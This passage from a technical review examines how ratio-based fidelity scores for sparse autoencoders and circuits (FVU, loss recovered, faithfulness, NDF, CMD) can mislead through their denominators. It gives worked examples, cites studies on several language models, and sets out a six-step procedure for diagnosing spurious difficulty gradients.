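Raw errors also provide evidence that some tokens are harder than others. Engels and colleagues used a linear function of the activation to predict more than 90% of the variation in the length of an SAE's error vector, and about half of the error vector itself. Normalization can't have produced this result because the errors weren't divided by anything. But if longer activations tend to have larger errors, part of the prediction may reflect the activation's length. Predicting the error relative to the activation's squared distance from the mean would show how much is left, though dividing by that distance could also affect the result.

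### Leaving out tokens

The easiest remedy is to drop the first position from the evaluation. Whether this works depends on the model and on how the researcher feeds in the text. The table shows PC1's share of the variance in Delisle and Tan's tests with 128-token contexts. The "opening marker" is a special token that some models are meant to receive at the start of every text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
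|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with opening marker | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without opening marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with opening marker | 76.5% | 66.7% |

For GPT-2, and for Llama with its marker, the remedy brings FVU to within about 4% of content FVU. For Qwen, PC1's share of 99.7% means that FVU still understates the content error by a factor of about 300. Gemma's dominant direction comes from the marker. PC1's share is 15% when the evaluation excludes all special tokens, and 9% when the researcher never adds the marker.

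A researcher can instead exclude unusually long activations wherever they occur. The training of Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, excluded them, but the cutoff is unpublished. Delisle and Tan therefore tried several cutoffs when they evaluated these SAEs on three layers of Qwen3-8B. The next table shows results for the SAEs with about 50 active latents. Its last column excludes activations more than ten times the median length, which removed 0.8% of tokens at each layer.

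| Layer | FVU on all tokens | FVU without the longest activations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

Layer 7 looks 14 times as hard as layer 30 with all tokens included, but it is the easiest of the three layers once the activations with the largest norms are removed. Its high score reflects real errors on tokens that the SAE's developers had kept out of its training. The low score at layer 30 comes mostly from the denominator, since content FVU there was already 0.30 with every token included.

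FVU can depend heavily on the cutoff used to exclude outliers. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing, so FVU stayed at 0.07 instead of rising to 0.28. Two studies could therefore both report that they "excluded outliers" and still get FVUs that differ fourfold for the same SAE.

Removing the longest activations from the training data but not the evaluation data makes the overall score worse. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on GPT-2 this way. On tokens like those it was trained on, it did slightly better than a standard SAE, with an FVU of 0.0930 against 0.0944. On all tokens, its FVU was 3.5, far worse than always returning the mean, because of the small number of tokens left out of training.

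### Removing the dominant direction

Content FVU needs no retraining and uses every token. To compute it, a researcher finds PC1 from a sample of activations, removes that direction from both the errors and the activations, and divides the remaining error by the remaining variance. This works for both Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-2. It also corrects for the shifted mean, as long as the shift lies along PC1.

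Delisle and Tan also removed PC1 before training. Their bypass method subtracts each activation's component along PC1, trains the SAE on the remainder, and adds the original component back to the reconstruction. Content FVU fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models. The increase in Qwen's loss from using reconstructions fell by 44%.

Bypass probably helps because PC1 had been taking up the SAE's limited number of active latents. On massive tokens, about 63 of the 64 active latents in standard SAEs for three of the models pointed partly along PC1. These latents also differed from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan picked the 50 latents in each SAE whose removal raised the model's loss the most. In Qwen, only 6% of them had a close match in another run, and bypass raised this to 99.5%.

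Reporting only content FVU leaves out something the model needs. When Delisle and Tan fixed every activation's PC1 coordinate at its average, Qwen's loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4, and GPT-2's rose from 3.9 to 4.7. Using the average for each token position left the loss of GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B almost unchanged, so PC1 seems to contain little beyond token position in those two models. In Qwen, the loss still rose to 4.4. A tool that got PC1 wrong in Qwen could therefore have an excellent content FVU and still badly damage the model's predictions, so both scores should be reported.

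### Whitening

Whitening rescales all directions instead of removing one. It expresses each activation in terms of its principal components, the perpendicular directions of largest, second-largest and so on down to smallest variance, and divides each component by its standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of 1. If direction $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$ and squared error $\epsilon_i$, and there are $d$ directions, the FVU after whitening is

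$$\text{FVU}_{\text{whitened}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\epsilon_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

This is the version of FVU that averages over coordinates, computed along the principal components. Using principal components removes the arbitrary choice of coordinates, but it still gives the direction with the least variance as much weight as the direction with the most.

Suppose 10 directions have a variance of 10 each, and a tool leaves a tenth of that variance unexplained. Another 90 directions have a variance of 0.01 each, and the tool ignores them. FVE computed from total variance is 0.89. After whitening, it is 0.09, because the 90 small directions now make up 90% of the total variance. The low score is a useful warning if the model uses those directions, but if they are noise, it penalizes the tool for leaving them out.

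To limit this, researchers usually add a constant to every variance before dividing, which keeps the smallest directions small. Delisle and Tan whitened activations before training, with a constant equal to one ten-thousandth of the variance along PC1, and converted the reconstructions back to the original scale for scoring. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut content FVU by 39%, about as much as the 38% from bypass with the same total budget. But the ordinary FVU rose to 2.4 times its previous value, because training put less weight on errors along PC1. The SAE trained without whitening therefore had the higher explained variance, despite its larger content error.

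The constant may partly explain the similar results in Qwen. Qwen's total content variance is only about 11 times the constant, so at most 11 directions can have variance above it, and the thousands of others stay much smaller than full whitening would make them. This version of whitening therefore mostly shrinks PC1. In the other three models tested, whitening changed content FVU by less than 2%, and in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B the model's loss with reconstructions got slightly worse.

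## Scores based on the model's output

Researchers also score interpretability tools by how the model's output changes when a reconstruction or a circuit replaces part of the computation. Most of these scores are ratios too. The denominator is the effect of deleting an activation or changing the prompt, and on some inputs that effect is close to zero.

### Loss recovered

A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69. Loss recovered compares three runs on the same text: unchanged, with reconstructions in place of one layer's activations, and with zeros in their place. If $L_{\text{clean}}$, $L_{\text{rec}}$ and $L_{\text{zero}}$ are the average losses, then

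$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rec}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rec}} - L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}} .$$

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE that always returns zeros scores 0% and one that reconstructs perfectly scores 100%. Karvonen and colleagues include the score in SAEBench, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses it, computing it on 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens.

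Suppose a model has a loss of 2 on a news article and 9 on a list of randomly chosen words, which nobody could predict well. If zeros replace its activations, the model can do little better than guess. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so say the loss rises to 11 on both texts. If an SAE's reconstructions replace the activations instead, the loss rises by 0.2 on each text.

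| | News article | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Loss added by the reconstructions | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loss added by zeroing | 9 | 2 |
| Loss recovered | 97.8% | 90.0% |

The unrecovered share is 4.5 times as large on the random words, although the SAE harmed the model's predictions equally on both texts. Zeroing harmed them less on the random words because the model was already predicting badly there. Any text that a model predicts badly could look hard for an SAE for the same reason.

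Rajamanoharan and colleagues average the losses before dividing, which makes the score a ratio of totals. This gives the two texts a combined score of 96.4% if they are equally long, while averaging their two percentages gives 93.9%. But if a researcher reports the texts separately, each score still has its own denominator.

### Other baselines for the loss

Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even poor reconstructions score well. On the news article, reconstructions that added 0.9 to the loss would still score 90%, although they would typically cut the probability of the correct token by more than half. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

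They consider this compute figure a more natural measure. Calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with training compute for that family of models, and few people outside the company that trained them know this. Comparing types of text this way would also require a separate curve for each type, because extra compute may help with some types more than others.

Another option is to replace the activations with their mean instead of zeros. A score of 0% then has the same meaning as an FVE of 0. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain that using the mean keeps the model closer to its usual activations and deletes only information that varies between inputs. They illustrate the difference with a tiny hand-built transformer that computes the share of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections carries only token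 positions, which are the same for every text. Zeroing this connection breaks the model, but replacing its activation with one from another text changes nothing.

Using the mean instead of zeros makes the score stricter but not neutral. If the mean added 4 to the loss on the article and 1 to the loss on the random words, the scores would be 95% and 80%, a wider gap than with zeros. Delisle and Tan's test on Qwen-2.5-7B showed that the mean can also be a very damaging replacement.

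A researcher can also leave the loss increase undivided, as *Gemma Scope* (2024) does for its main score. It found larger increases for SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, than for SAEs on the output of a single attention or MLP layer. The suggested reason is that one layer contributes only a small part of the total, so even a large error in its output hardly affects later layers.

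Loss recovered could easily rank these SAEs the other way. Suppose a residual-stream SAE adds 0.3 to the loss where zeroing the activations adds 9, and an MLP SAE adds 0.02 where zeroing adds 0.1. The first recovers 97% and the second only 80%, although the first increases the loss by fifteen times as much.

The loss increase depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, and it can be negative when a reconstruction happens to help. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens. If $p_k$ is the model's normal probability for token $k$ and $q_k$ its probability with the reconstruction in place, then

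$$\text{KL} = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k} .$$

KL is never negative, so a lucky change on one token can't cancel an unlucky change on another. It has no denominator that varies with the input, but it still depends on how confident the model was. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and a reconstruction lowers one token's logit (its score before the scores are converted to probabilities) by 1. If the model gave that token a probability of 99%, KL is 0.007. If it gave both tokens 50%, the same change makes KL 0.12, 17 times as large.

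*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a related problem with a KL-based score used to test whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. The score depended strongly and unevenly on how spread out the answer probabilities were. It became unstable when nearly all the probability was on one answer, so some large values probably reflected that instability rather than the model's reasoning.

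### Circuit faithfulness

In the definition of circuit faithfulness that Mueller and colleagues use for MIB, $m$ is the difference in logits between two competing answers, such as "Mary" and "John". Write $m(\mathcal{N})$ for its value in the full model, $m(\mathcal{C})$ when only the circuit works normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ when every component is disabled. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)} = 1 - \frac{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\mathcal{C})}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

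The last denominator is the full effect, and the numerator is the amount by which the circuit misses. To disable a component, researchers usually give it the activation it would have had on a corrupted prompt, a similar prompt that calls for a different answer.

In a constructed example, a circuit misses by 0.3 on two prompts.

| | Full effect | Circuit's effect | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
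| Strong prompt | 4 | 3.7 | 92.5% |
| Weak prompt | 0.2 | −0.1 | −50% |

The mean of ratios is 21%. The ratio of totals is 3.6/4.2, or 86%. Someone could therefore describe this circuit as recovering either most of the model's behavior or only a small part of it.

A fixed passing threshold has the same problem. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of why models refuse requests or flatter users, calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the full effect. A circuit could then pass on the strong prompt despite falling 0.6 short of the full effect, but fail on the weak prompt for falling 0.04 short.

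### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit score is the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 for the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes the sentence about Mary and John. They averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. They didn't subtract a baseline, which is reasonable if the disabled model doesn't prefer either name.

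Miller and colleagues reversed the order, computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages, which gave a substantially higher result. By the covariance formula for averaging reconstruction scores, the circuit therefore recovered a higher percentage on prompts where the full model's logit difference was small. The constructed example above showed the opposite pattern. Both patterns are possible because a small denominator magnifies overshoots as well as shortfalls. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. For instance, a logit difference of 0.01 in the full model and 2 in the circuit would give 20,000%.

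Even without these outliers, scores varied widely, with the middle half of the prompts spanning as much as 50 percentage points. Scores were also higher when the person who gives something away came first in the opening sentence ("John and Mary went to the store, and John gave...") than when that person came second. The circuit may work better on the first version of the task, but if the full model's logit difference is larger there, the same shortfall from it would also give a higher percentage.

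The scores also depended on how Miller and colleagues disabled components. Scores were higher when they disabled connections instead of whole components, and the median went well above 100% in the version closest to Wang and colleagues' original hypothesis. Using activations from individual corrupted prompts instead of their mean lowered the scores. Miller and colleagues found the variation between prompts concerning, because a circuit that matches the model only on average may greatly overshoot on some prompts and fall far short on others.

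### Small effects and poor scores

In June 2026, Wu, Tonin and Cevher argued in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this variation is "largely benign". They attributed the worst scores to the definition of faithfulness rather than to defects in the circuits.

They studied GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on three tasks, and used the two smallest models to analyze individual prompts. The first task was the sentence about Mary and John. The second was subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb, and the corrupted prompt has "books" instead of "book". The third was greater-than, where the prompt is a sentence about something that lasted from, say, the year 1345 to the year 13__, and the model has to complete the second year with a number above 45. The corrupted prompt replaces the first year with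 1301.

For each pair of prompts, the full effect $Q$ is the change in the model's preference between right and wrong answers as the corrupted prompt becomes the clean one. Wu and colleagues measured preference in logits for the names and in probabilities for the other two tasks. They avoided KL because rounding sometimes gave a token a probability of exactly zero, which makes KL infinite. If the circuit produces an effect $Q_{\mathcal{C}}$, its unfaithfulness and its raw gap are

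$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\mathcal{C}}}{Q}\right|, \qquad U' = |Q - Q_{\mathcal{C}}| = U\,|Q| .$$

Scores might vary because a single circuit suits some prompts better than others. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method estimates how much each edge contributes to the full effect and keeps roughly the edges with the largest contributions, up to a fixed number. Scores still varied widely. On one subject–verb template in GPT-2 small, with circuits of up to 826 edges (about 2.5% of the model's total), most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20.

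That prompt's score also changed erratically with circuit size. Its unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and went as high as about 80 with more. Wu and colleagues think the 31-edge circuit matched the model partly by coincidence, since two different functions can agree at one point. They therefore gave each circuit the highest unfaithfulness found at its own size or any larger size.

On this template, the circuits' raw gap was larger on prompts with a larger full effect, but it grew less than proportionally, so unfaithfulness fell. An error-variance slope between 0 and 1 gives the same pattern.

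### Selective contribution scaling

Dividing by a small number makes a miss look large, but this doesn't explain why the miss doesn't shrink along with the effect. Wu and colleagues propose a mechanism they call selective contribution scaling. When the full effect grows from one prompt to another, the contributions of the most important edges grow a lot, while those of the many minor edges hardly change.

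In a constructed example, 2 major and 20 minor edges produce the whole effect, and the circuit contains only the major ones.

| | Strong prompt | Weak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the 2 major edges | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Contribution of the 20 minor edges | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Full effect | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Raw gap | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The weak prompt has half the raw gap of the strong prompt but ten times the unfaithfulness. The circuit has the same two edges on both prompts, and it contains 95% of the contributions on the strong prompt but 50% on the weak one.

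To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues ranked each prompt's edges by the absolute size of their scores and measured how diffuse the scores were. If $u_\ell$ is the share of the total belonging to the edge ranked $\ell$, their measure is

$$\mu = \sum_{\ell} \ell\, u_\ell ,$$

the average rank weighted by score. It is larger when minor edges matter more. In the table, it is 2.05 for the strong prompt and 7.0 for the weak one, assuming that edges of the same kind contribute equally.

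Wu and colleagues found, as they expected, that prompts with smaller effects had more diffuse scores, that circuits for prompts with more diffuse scores contained a smaller share of the total, and that circuits with a smaller share had higher unfaithfulness. When they checked these links on all templates of the three tasks and across a range of circuit sizes, most of the trends held, but many individual correlations were not significant. They point out that little variation remains to explain when all the circuits for a template are highly faithful.

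The evidence that the raw gap rises with the full effect is weaker than the evidence that unfaithfulness falls. On the greater-than task, the gap first rose with the full effect and then fell, so Wu and colleagues left out the prompts beyond the first 70% of each template's range of effects. Where the gap falls, strong prompts score better on both measures, so the denominator can't fully explain why weak prompts look harder. Another exception was a template with only 11 prompts, too few to support much of a conclusion.

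### The case for the ratio of totals

Wu and colleagues recommend summing the effects over prompts before dividing:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\sum_n Q_{\mathcal{C}}^{\,n}}{\sum_n Q^{\,n}} ,$$

where $n$ runs over the prompts. One reason is consistency, because methods for finding circuits usually average each edge's score over all prompts. They therefore look for edges that explain the summed effect, and this ratio measures how much of it they found. (A researcher could instead divide each prompt's scores by its full effect before averaging, which would match the mean of ratios.)

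Their other reason is that weak prompts shouldn't dominate the result. A single prompt with an unfaithfulness of 20 outweighs a hundred prompts with 0.1 in the mean of ratios, whereas the ratio of totals counts a miss of a given size the same whatever its prompt's full effect.

The ratio of totals has a serious weakness, however, because its errors have signs and can cancel. Suppose the full effect is 2 on each of two prompts, and the circuit produces 3 on one and 1 on the other. Its faithfulness is 4/4, or 100%, although it is wrong by half on both. This is the balancing that worried Miller and colleagues. Taking absolute values first prevents it:

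$$\frac{\sum_n |Q^{\,n} - Q_{\mathcal{C}}^{\,n}|}{\sum_n |Q^{\,n}|} .$$

This gives an unfaithfulness of 0.5 for the two prompts, and it still doesn't let weak prompts dominate.

Neither version removes the denominator's effect on comparisons between groups. If one template has full effects near 4 and another has effects near 0.2, a shortfall of 0.3 on every prompt gives ratios of totals of about 92.5% and −50%. Wu and colleagues found that models also use different circuits for different phrasings of the same task, sometimes with almost no edges in common. A gap in scores between two templates could therefore come from the size of the effect, the circuit, or both.

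### How benign is the variation?

Wu and colleagues argue convincingly that the most extreme scores, such as an unfaithfulness of 20 on a prompt with almost no effect, don't mean that the circuit's output is wildly different from the model's. But the opposite correlations don't make the raw gap a neutral measure. A circuit with no edges misses by the full effect, so its raw gap is only 0.2 on a prompt with an effect of 0.2. That is a better score than the 0.3 gap of a circuit that recovers 3.7 out of 4 on a strong prompt.

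The proposed mechanism also implies a real difference between prompts. If minor edges account for half of a weak effect, a small circuit leaves out half of the explanation, and explaining why the model slightly prefers one answer takes more edges. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that comparing unfaithfulness between prompts is informative, since higher unfaithfulness goes with a smaller share of the contributions, although they write that the comparison doesn't show whose circuit better recovers the model's behavior. Weak prompts are harder in the reasonable sense that they need more edges for the same relative accuracy.

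Two prompts that Wu and colleagues describe in detail don't fit the usual pattern for raw gaps. Both come from the subject–verb task in GPT-2 small, with circuits limited to 826 edges. On the first, the full model gives the correct verbs 0.353 more probability than the wrong ones, and the circuit gives them 0.336 more. On the second, the values are 0.120 and 0.072. The raw gap is 0.016 on the first prompt and 0.048 on the second, where the full model's preference is weaker, so the second circuit does worse in absolute terms as well as relative to the full model. Two prompts are weak evidence, especially since Wu and colleagues chose them to illustrate something else.

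The two prompts were chosen to show what happens when a circuit found on one prompt is applied to another. With the first prompt's circuit in place, the second prompt's value fell from 0.120 to −0.224, so the model favored the wrong verbs. The raw gap of 0.344 is enough to show that this is a serious failure, without dividing it by anything.

### Clipped scores

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question, so they can't avoid weak effects by averaging over prompts first. They propose Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), which treats overshoot and shortfall alike and limits how much damage one question can do:

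$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\!\left(\left|\frac{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\mathcal{C})}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}\right|,\ 1\right) .$$

NDF is 1 when the circuit matches the model and 0 when the circuit's error is at least as large as the full effect. For the earlier pair of prompts, with effects of 4 and 0.2, NDF is 0.925 and 0. The average is 0.46, compared with 0.21 without clipping and 0.86 for the ratio of totals.

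Wu and Barez illustrate the score on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with three marketing questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Here $m$ is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The corrupted prompt keeps the options but replaces the question with a request for the most likely answer. The column of misses below is calculated from their values.

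| | Full model | Corrupted prompt | Circuit | Miss | Unclipped faithfulness | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| Question 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Question 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 1.09 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

Clipping hides the difference between questions 1 and 3. On question 3, the model is almost certain of the correct answer and the circuit no longer favors it. On question 1, neither the model nor the circuit has much preference. The miss is nearly eight times as large on question 3, but the NDF is 0 on both. A reader who sees only the zeros can't tell whether the circuit failed or the model had little preference to explain.

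NDF also doesn't show whether a miss is an overshoot or an undershoot. An unclipped score of 2.15 at least shows an overshoot, which is why *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* reports values above 100% without clipping them.

In return, the averages become much steadier. On 152 astronomy questions from MMLU, average unclipped faithfulness fluctuated so widely as Wu and Barez added edges to their circuits that they couldn't tell when the circuits were improving. NDF showed the improvement more clearly. With their best method, circuits containing 1.3% of the model's edges reached an NDF of about 0.6 on MMLU.

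Random circuits also scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on these multiple-choice questions, so a score slightly above zero may not mean that a circuit is useful. A useless circuit sometimes comes close to the model's output by chance, and clipping prevents large misses on other questions from offsetting these matches.

NDF does seem to track something useful. Wu and Barez took 50 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly preferred "he" to "she", found a circuit for each, and used SAEs to identify gender-related latents in the circuits. Removing these latents reduced the bias by 0.91 logits for the 27 prompts with an NDF above 0.8, and by 0.32 for the others. The high-NDF group started with an 11% larger bias, which is too little to explain a nearly threefold difference.

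They also say that faithful circuits are easier to find when the model is more confident. Their explanation may be right, but confident answers often have a larger full effect, and dividing by a larger effect would raise NDF, with or without clipping, even if the circuits were no better.

### Circuit–model distance

NDF adapts a score from MIB, the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD). Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare methods for finding circuits, so they average over circuit sizes. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share $k$ of the model's edges, they define

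$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk, \qquad \text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk .$$

In practice, they estimate the areas by testing ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. CMD is 0 for a method whose circuits always match the model. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that favor the correct answer, including those that overshoot. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 adds to CPR, but in CMD its distance from the model is half the full effect. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition that used both scores.

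CMD is symmetric like NDF, but it has no upper limit. Mueller and colleagues chose not to bound it because they couldn't anticipate the best and worst possible values, so a bound would lose information. In Wu and Barez's formulas, CMD takes the absolute value after measuring the model's overall performance on a dataset, whereas NDF takes it for each question. Overshoots and shortfalls on different prompts can therefore cancel in CMD but not in NDF.

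The denominator doesn't distort comparisons between methods on one model and task, since every method faces the same full effect. Mueller and colleagues designed CMD for these comparisons. Their table also includes scores for different tasks, which are harder to compare. For Llama-3.1-8B, a leading method had a CMD of 0.01 on the sentences about Mary and John, 0.00 on arithmetic, 0.14 on simple multiple-choice questions and 0.22 on difficult science questions. The science score may be higher because those questions involve more of the model. But their corrupted prompts might also change the model's preference less, so that the same miss produces a larger CMD.

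### Scoring by agreement

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) avoids the division. It gives the model and the circuit the same list of possible answers and checks whether they choose the same one. Because the circuit's choice is compared with the model's rather than with the correct answer, a good circuit must also reproduce the model's mistakes.

Agreement has no denominator that can approach zero, but circuits still score worse on prompts where the model's top answer has only a small lead. Suppose a circuit lowers the top answer's lead by 0.3. If the lead was 4, the top answer stays the same and the circuit scores 1. If the lead was 0.2, another answer moves ahead and the circuit scores 0. The error is the same size in both cases, but the prompt with the smaller lead again looks harder. Agreement can also hide large errors, since a circuit that cuts the lead from 4 to 0.1 still scores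 1.

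## Testing whether a difficulty gradient comes from the denominator

A program that computes a fidelity score already computes the error and the reference, so finding out which of them produced a difficulty gradient seldom takes new experiments. The procedure has six steps, and a constructed dataset can show what each one adds. The dataset contains a tool's squared error on four groups of text of equal size, with each group's own variance as the reference.

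| Group | Variance | Squared error | Normalized MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
| B | 50 | 11 | 0.22 |
| C | 100 | 16 | 0.16 |
| D | 50 | 15 | 0.30 |

Group A is the hardest and C the easiest by normalized MSE, but by raw error C is the hardest and A the easiest. A, B and C all lie on the line error = 6 + 0.1V, where V is the variance, and D lies 4 above it, but neither ranking shows this.

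### Separating the error from the reference

The first step is to plot the error and the variance separately, preferably on logarithmic scales, where the gap between two groups' scores equals the gap in error minus the gap in variance. From C to A, the error halves and the variance falls to a fifth, so normalized MSE rises 2.5-fold. The score rises even though the error falls, so the denominator produces the whole gradient. From B to D, the variance stays the same and the error rises by 36%, which accounts for the whole difference in their scores.

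This subtraction works only for a ratio of totals. A researcher whose score averages per-token ratios should also compute the ratio of totals before looking for a cause.

The second step is to divide every error by the same reference, in this case the variance of all the data, which includes the differences between the groups' means. If that variance is 100, the scores become 0.08 for A, 0.11 for B, 0.16 for C and 0.15 for D. The order of A, B and C has reversed, which confirms that their original gradient depended on using a separate denominator for each group.

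However, a shared reference only reproduces the ranking by absolute error. To judge whether C's error is large for a group with a variance of 100, the researcher needs to know how error normally grows with variance.

### Estimating the slope

The third step is to estimate the error-variance slope. Regressing log error on log variance for A, B and C gives a slope of 0.43, so doubling the variance raises the error by about 34%. Raw error and normalized MSE rank groups in opposite orders when the slope is between 0 and 1, as it is here.

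The 95% confidence interval for this slope runs from −0.26 to 1.12, so it includes both 0, where error doesn't depend on variance, and 1, where error is proportional to variance. The interval is this wide even though the three groups lie exactly on a straight line on linear scales. The only scatter in the fit comes from that line curving slightly on logarithmic scales. With ten groups at each of the three points, the interval would shrink to 0.41–0.45.

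A researcher with only a few groups can get more data points by splitting them into batches of documents, provided the batches differ in variance. To estimate the slope's uncertainty, the researcher can resample the documents with replacement and recompute the slope, repeating this about a thousand times. Resampling whole documents is better than resampling single tokens, because tokens from the same document resemble one another.

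Each draw should include a new estimate of the variance. In Franz's simulations of confidence limits for ratios, treating the denominator as a known constant made the intervals too narrow whenever the denominator varied more than the numerator.

### Comparing groups with the same variance

The fourth step is to compare groups with equal variance. B and D both have a variance of 50, so D's error is 1.36 times B's whichever reference the researcher uses. This comparison also doesn't depend on the shape of the line.

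Real groups rarely match this closely. A researcher can instead pair batches of nearly equal variance, one from each group, and compare the errors within each pair. Another option is analysis of covariance, which Franz describes as a regression with a separate parameter for each group. Here it would fit error against variance, with one slope for all the batches and a separate intercept for each group. The difference between two groups' intercepts is the difference in their error at equal variance. This assumes that both groups have the same slope, which the researcher can check by fitting each group separately.

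Matching can greatly shrink an effect. Naihin and Stambler tested whether a latent's influence on the output of Qwen3-8B is better predicted by the cosine between the latent's direction and the activation or by their inner product. Unlike the cosine, the inner product depends on the activation's length. Over all tokens, the cosine was the better predictor for 80% to 87% of latents. When the tokens were split into quarters by activation length, the cosine was better within those quarters for only 40% to 70% of latents, where chance would give 50%. Most of the overall advantage therefore came from comparing short activations with long ones.

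Dividing one tool's error by another's on the same group also cancels the denominator, because both errors are normalized by the same reference. For example, on the quarter of tokens with the largest activation norms, Naihin and Stambler's standard SAE had an FVE of −184, and their SAE with a cosine-based encoder had 0.33. The unexplained shares (1 − FVE) are about 185 and 0.67, so the standard SAE's squared error was about 275 times as large.

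The cosine-based SAE's FVE was 0.78 in the quarter with the next-longest activations, so its unexplained share of the variance tripled from one quarter to the next. That could still come from larger errors, a smaller variance, or both.

### Simulating the scores

The fifth step is to check what gradient the scoring method would produce if the answer were already known. The researcher adds random vectors to the real activations in place of the tool's errors. In one simulation, the added vectors have the same squared length in every group. In the other, their squared length is a fixed fraction of the group's variance. In the table, the first simulation uses the average error, 12.5, as the squared length, and the second uses the ratio of total error to total variance, 50/220, as the fraction.

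| Group | Observed normalized MSE | With equal error | With proportional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

A's score would be 5 times C's if their errors were equal, and the same as C's if their errors were proportional to their denominators. The observed ratio of 2.5 falls between the two, consistent with the slope of 0.43. Neither simulation produces a difference between B and D.

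Simple arithmetic would have given the same table, but running the simulated reconstructions through the scoring code also tests the rest of that code. For example, if the code averages per-token scores, a group with many tokens near the mean can look hard even in the simulation with proportional errors. Repeating the simulation on random draws of documents shows how large a gradient can arise by chance.

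### Checking the model's output

The sixth step is to replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure how much this degrades the model's output in each group. The researcher should use either the raw increase in loss or the KL divergence, because loss recovered has its own denominator.

Suppose the loss rises by 0.02 on A, 0.03 on B, 0.04 on C and 0.08 on D. The reconstructions then do the most harm on D, although it came second in both original rankings. If the loss had risen most on A, normalized MSE would have been the better guide. This could happen if the model's predictions depended on small differences among A's activations.

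The damage also depends on the type of error and the layer where it occurs. In Naihin and Stambler's test on Qwen3-8B, swapping directions changed the output 87 times as much as swapping lengths at layer 9, and 2,560 times as much at layer 27. Squared error doesn't distinguish direction errors from length errors, so a group whose reconstructions mostly have the wrong length may look very hard late in the network while those errors do almost no harm there.

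### Noise in the variance

The test can go wrong in several ways. One is that the researcher has only an estimate of each group's variance. Franz explains that random error in a predictor biases the estimated slope toward zero, which statisticians call attenuation. If the same accidents of sampling affect both the predictor and the outcome, the slope can also come out too high. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the groups' true log variances, $\tau^2$ for the variance of the noise in the estimates, and $c$ for the covariance of that noise with the noise in log error. The expected slope is then approximately

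$$\hat{b} \approx \frac{b\,\sigma^2 + c}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2} .$$

For example, suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.25, with independent noise, so that $c$ is zero. A tool whose error is exactly proportional to variance has a true slope of 1, but the estimated slope is 0.8. Normalized MSE then seems to fall as variance rises, and a group with half the variance of another looks about 15% harder. This happens because some groups have a low measured variance only by chance, and dividing by it makes their scores too high.

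The noise usually isn't independent, because researchers tend to compute the error and the variance from the same tokens. If a few extreme tokens raise both by the same factor, $c$ equals $\tau^2$. A true slope of 0 would then appear as 0.2, while a true slope of 1 would be unaffected.

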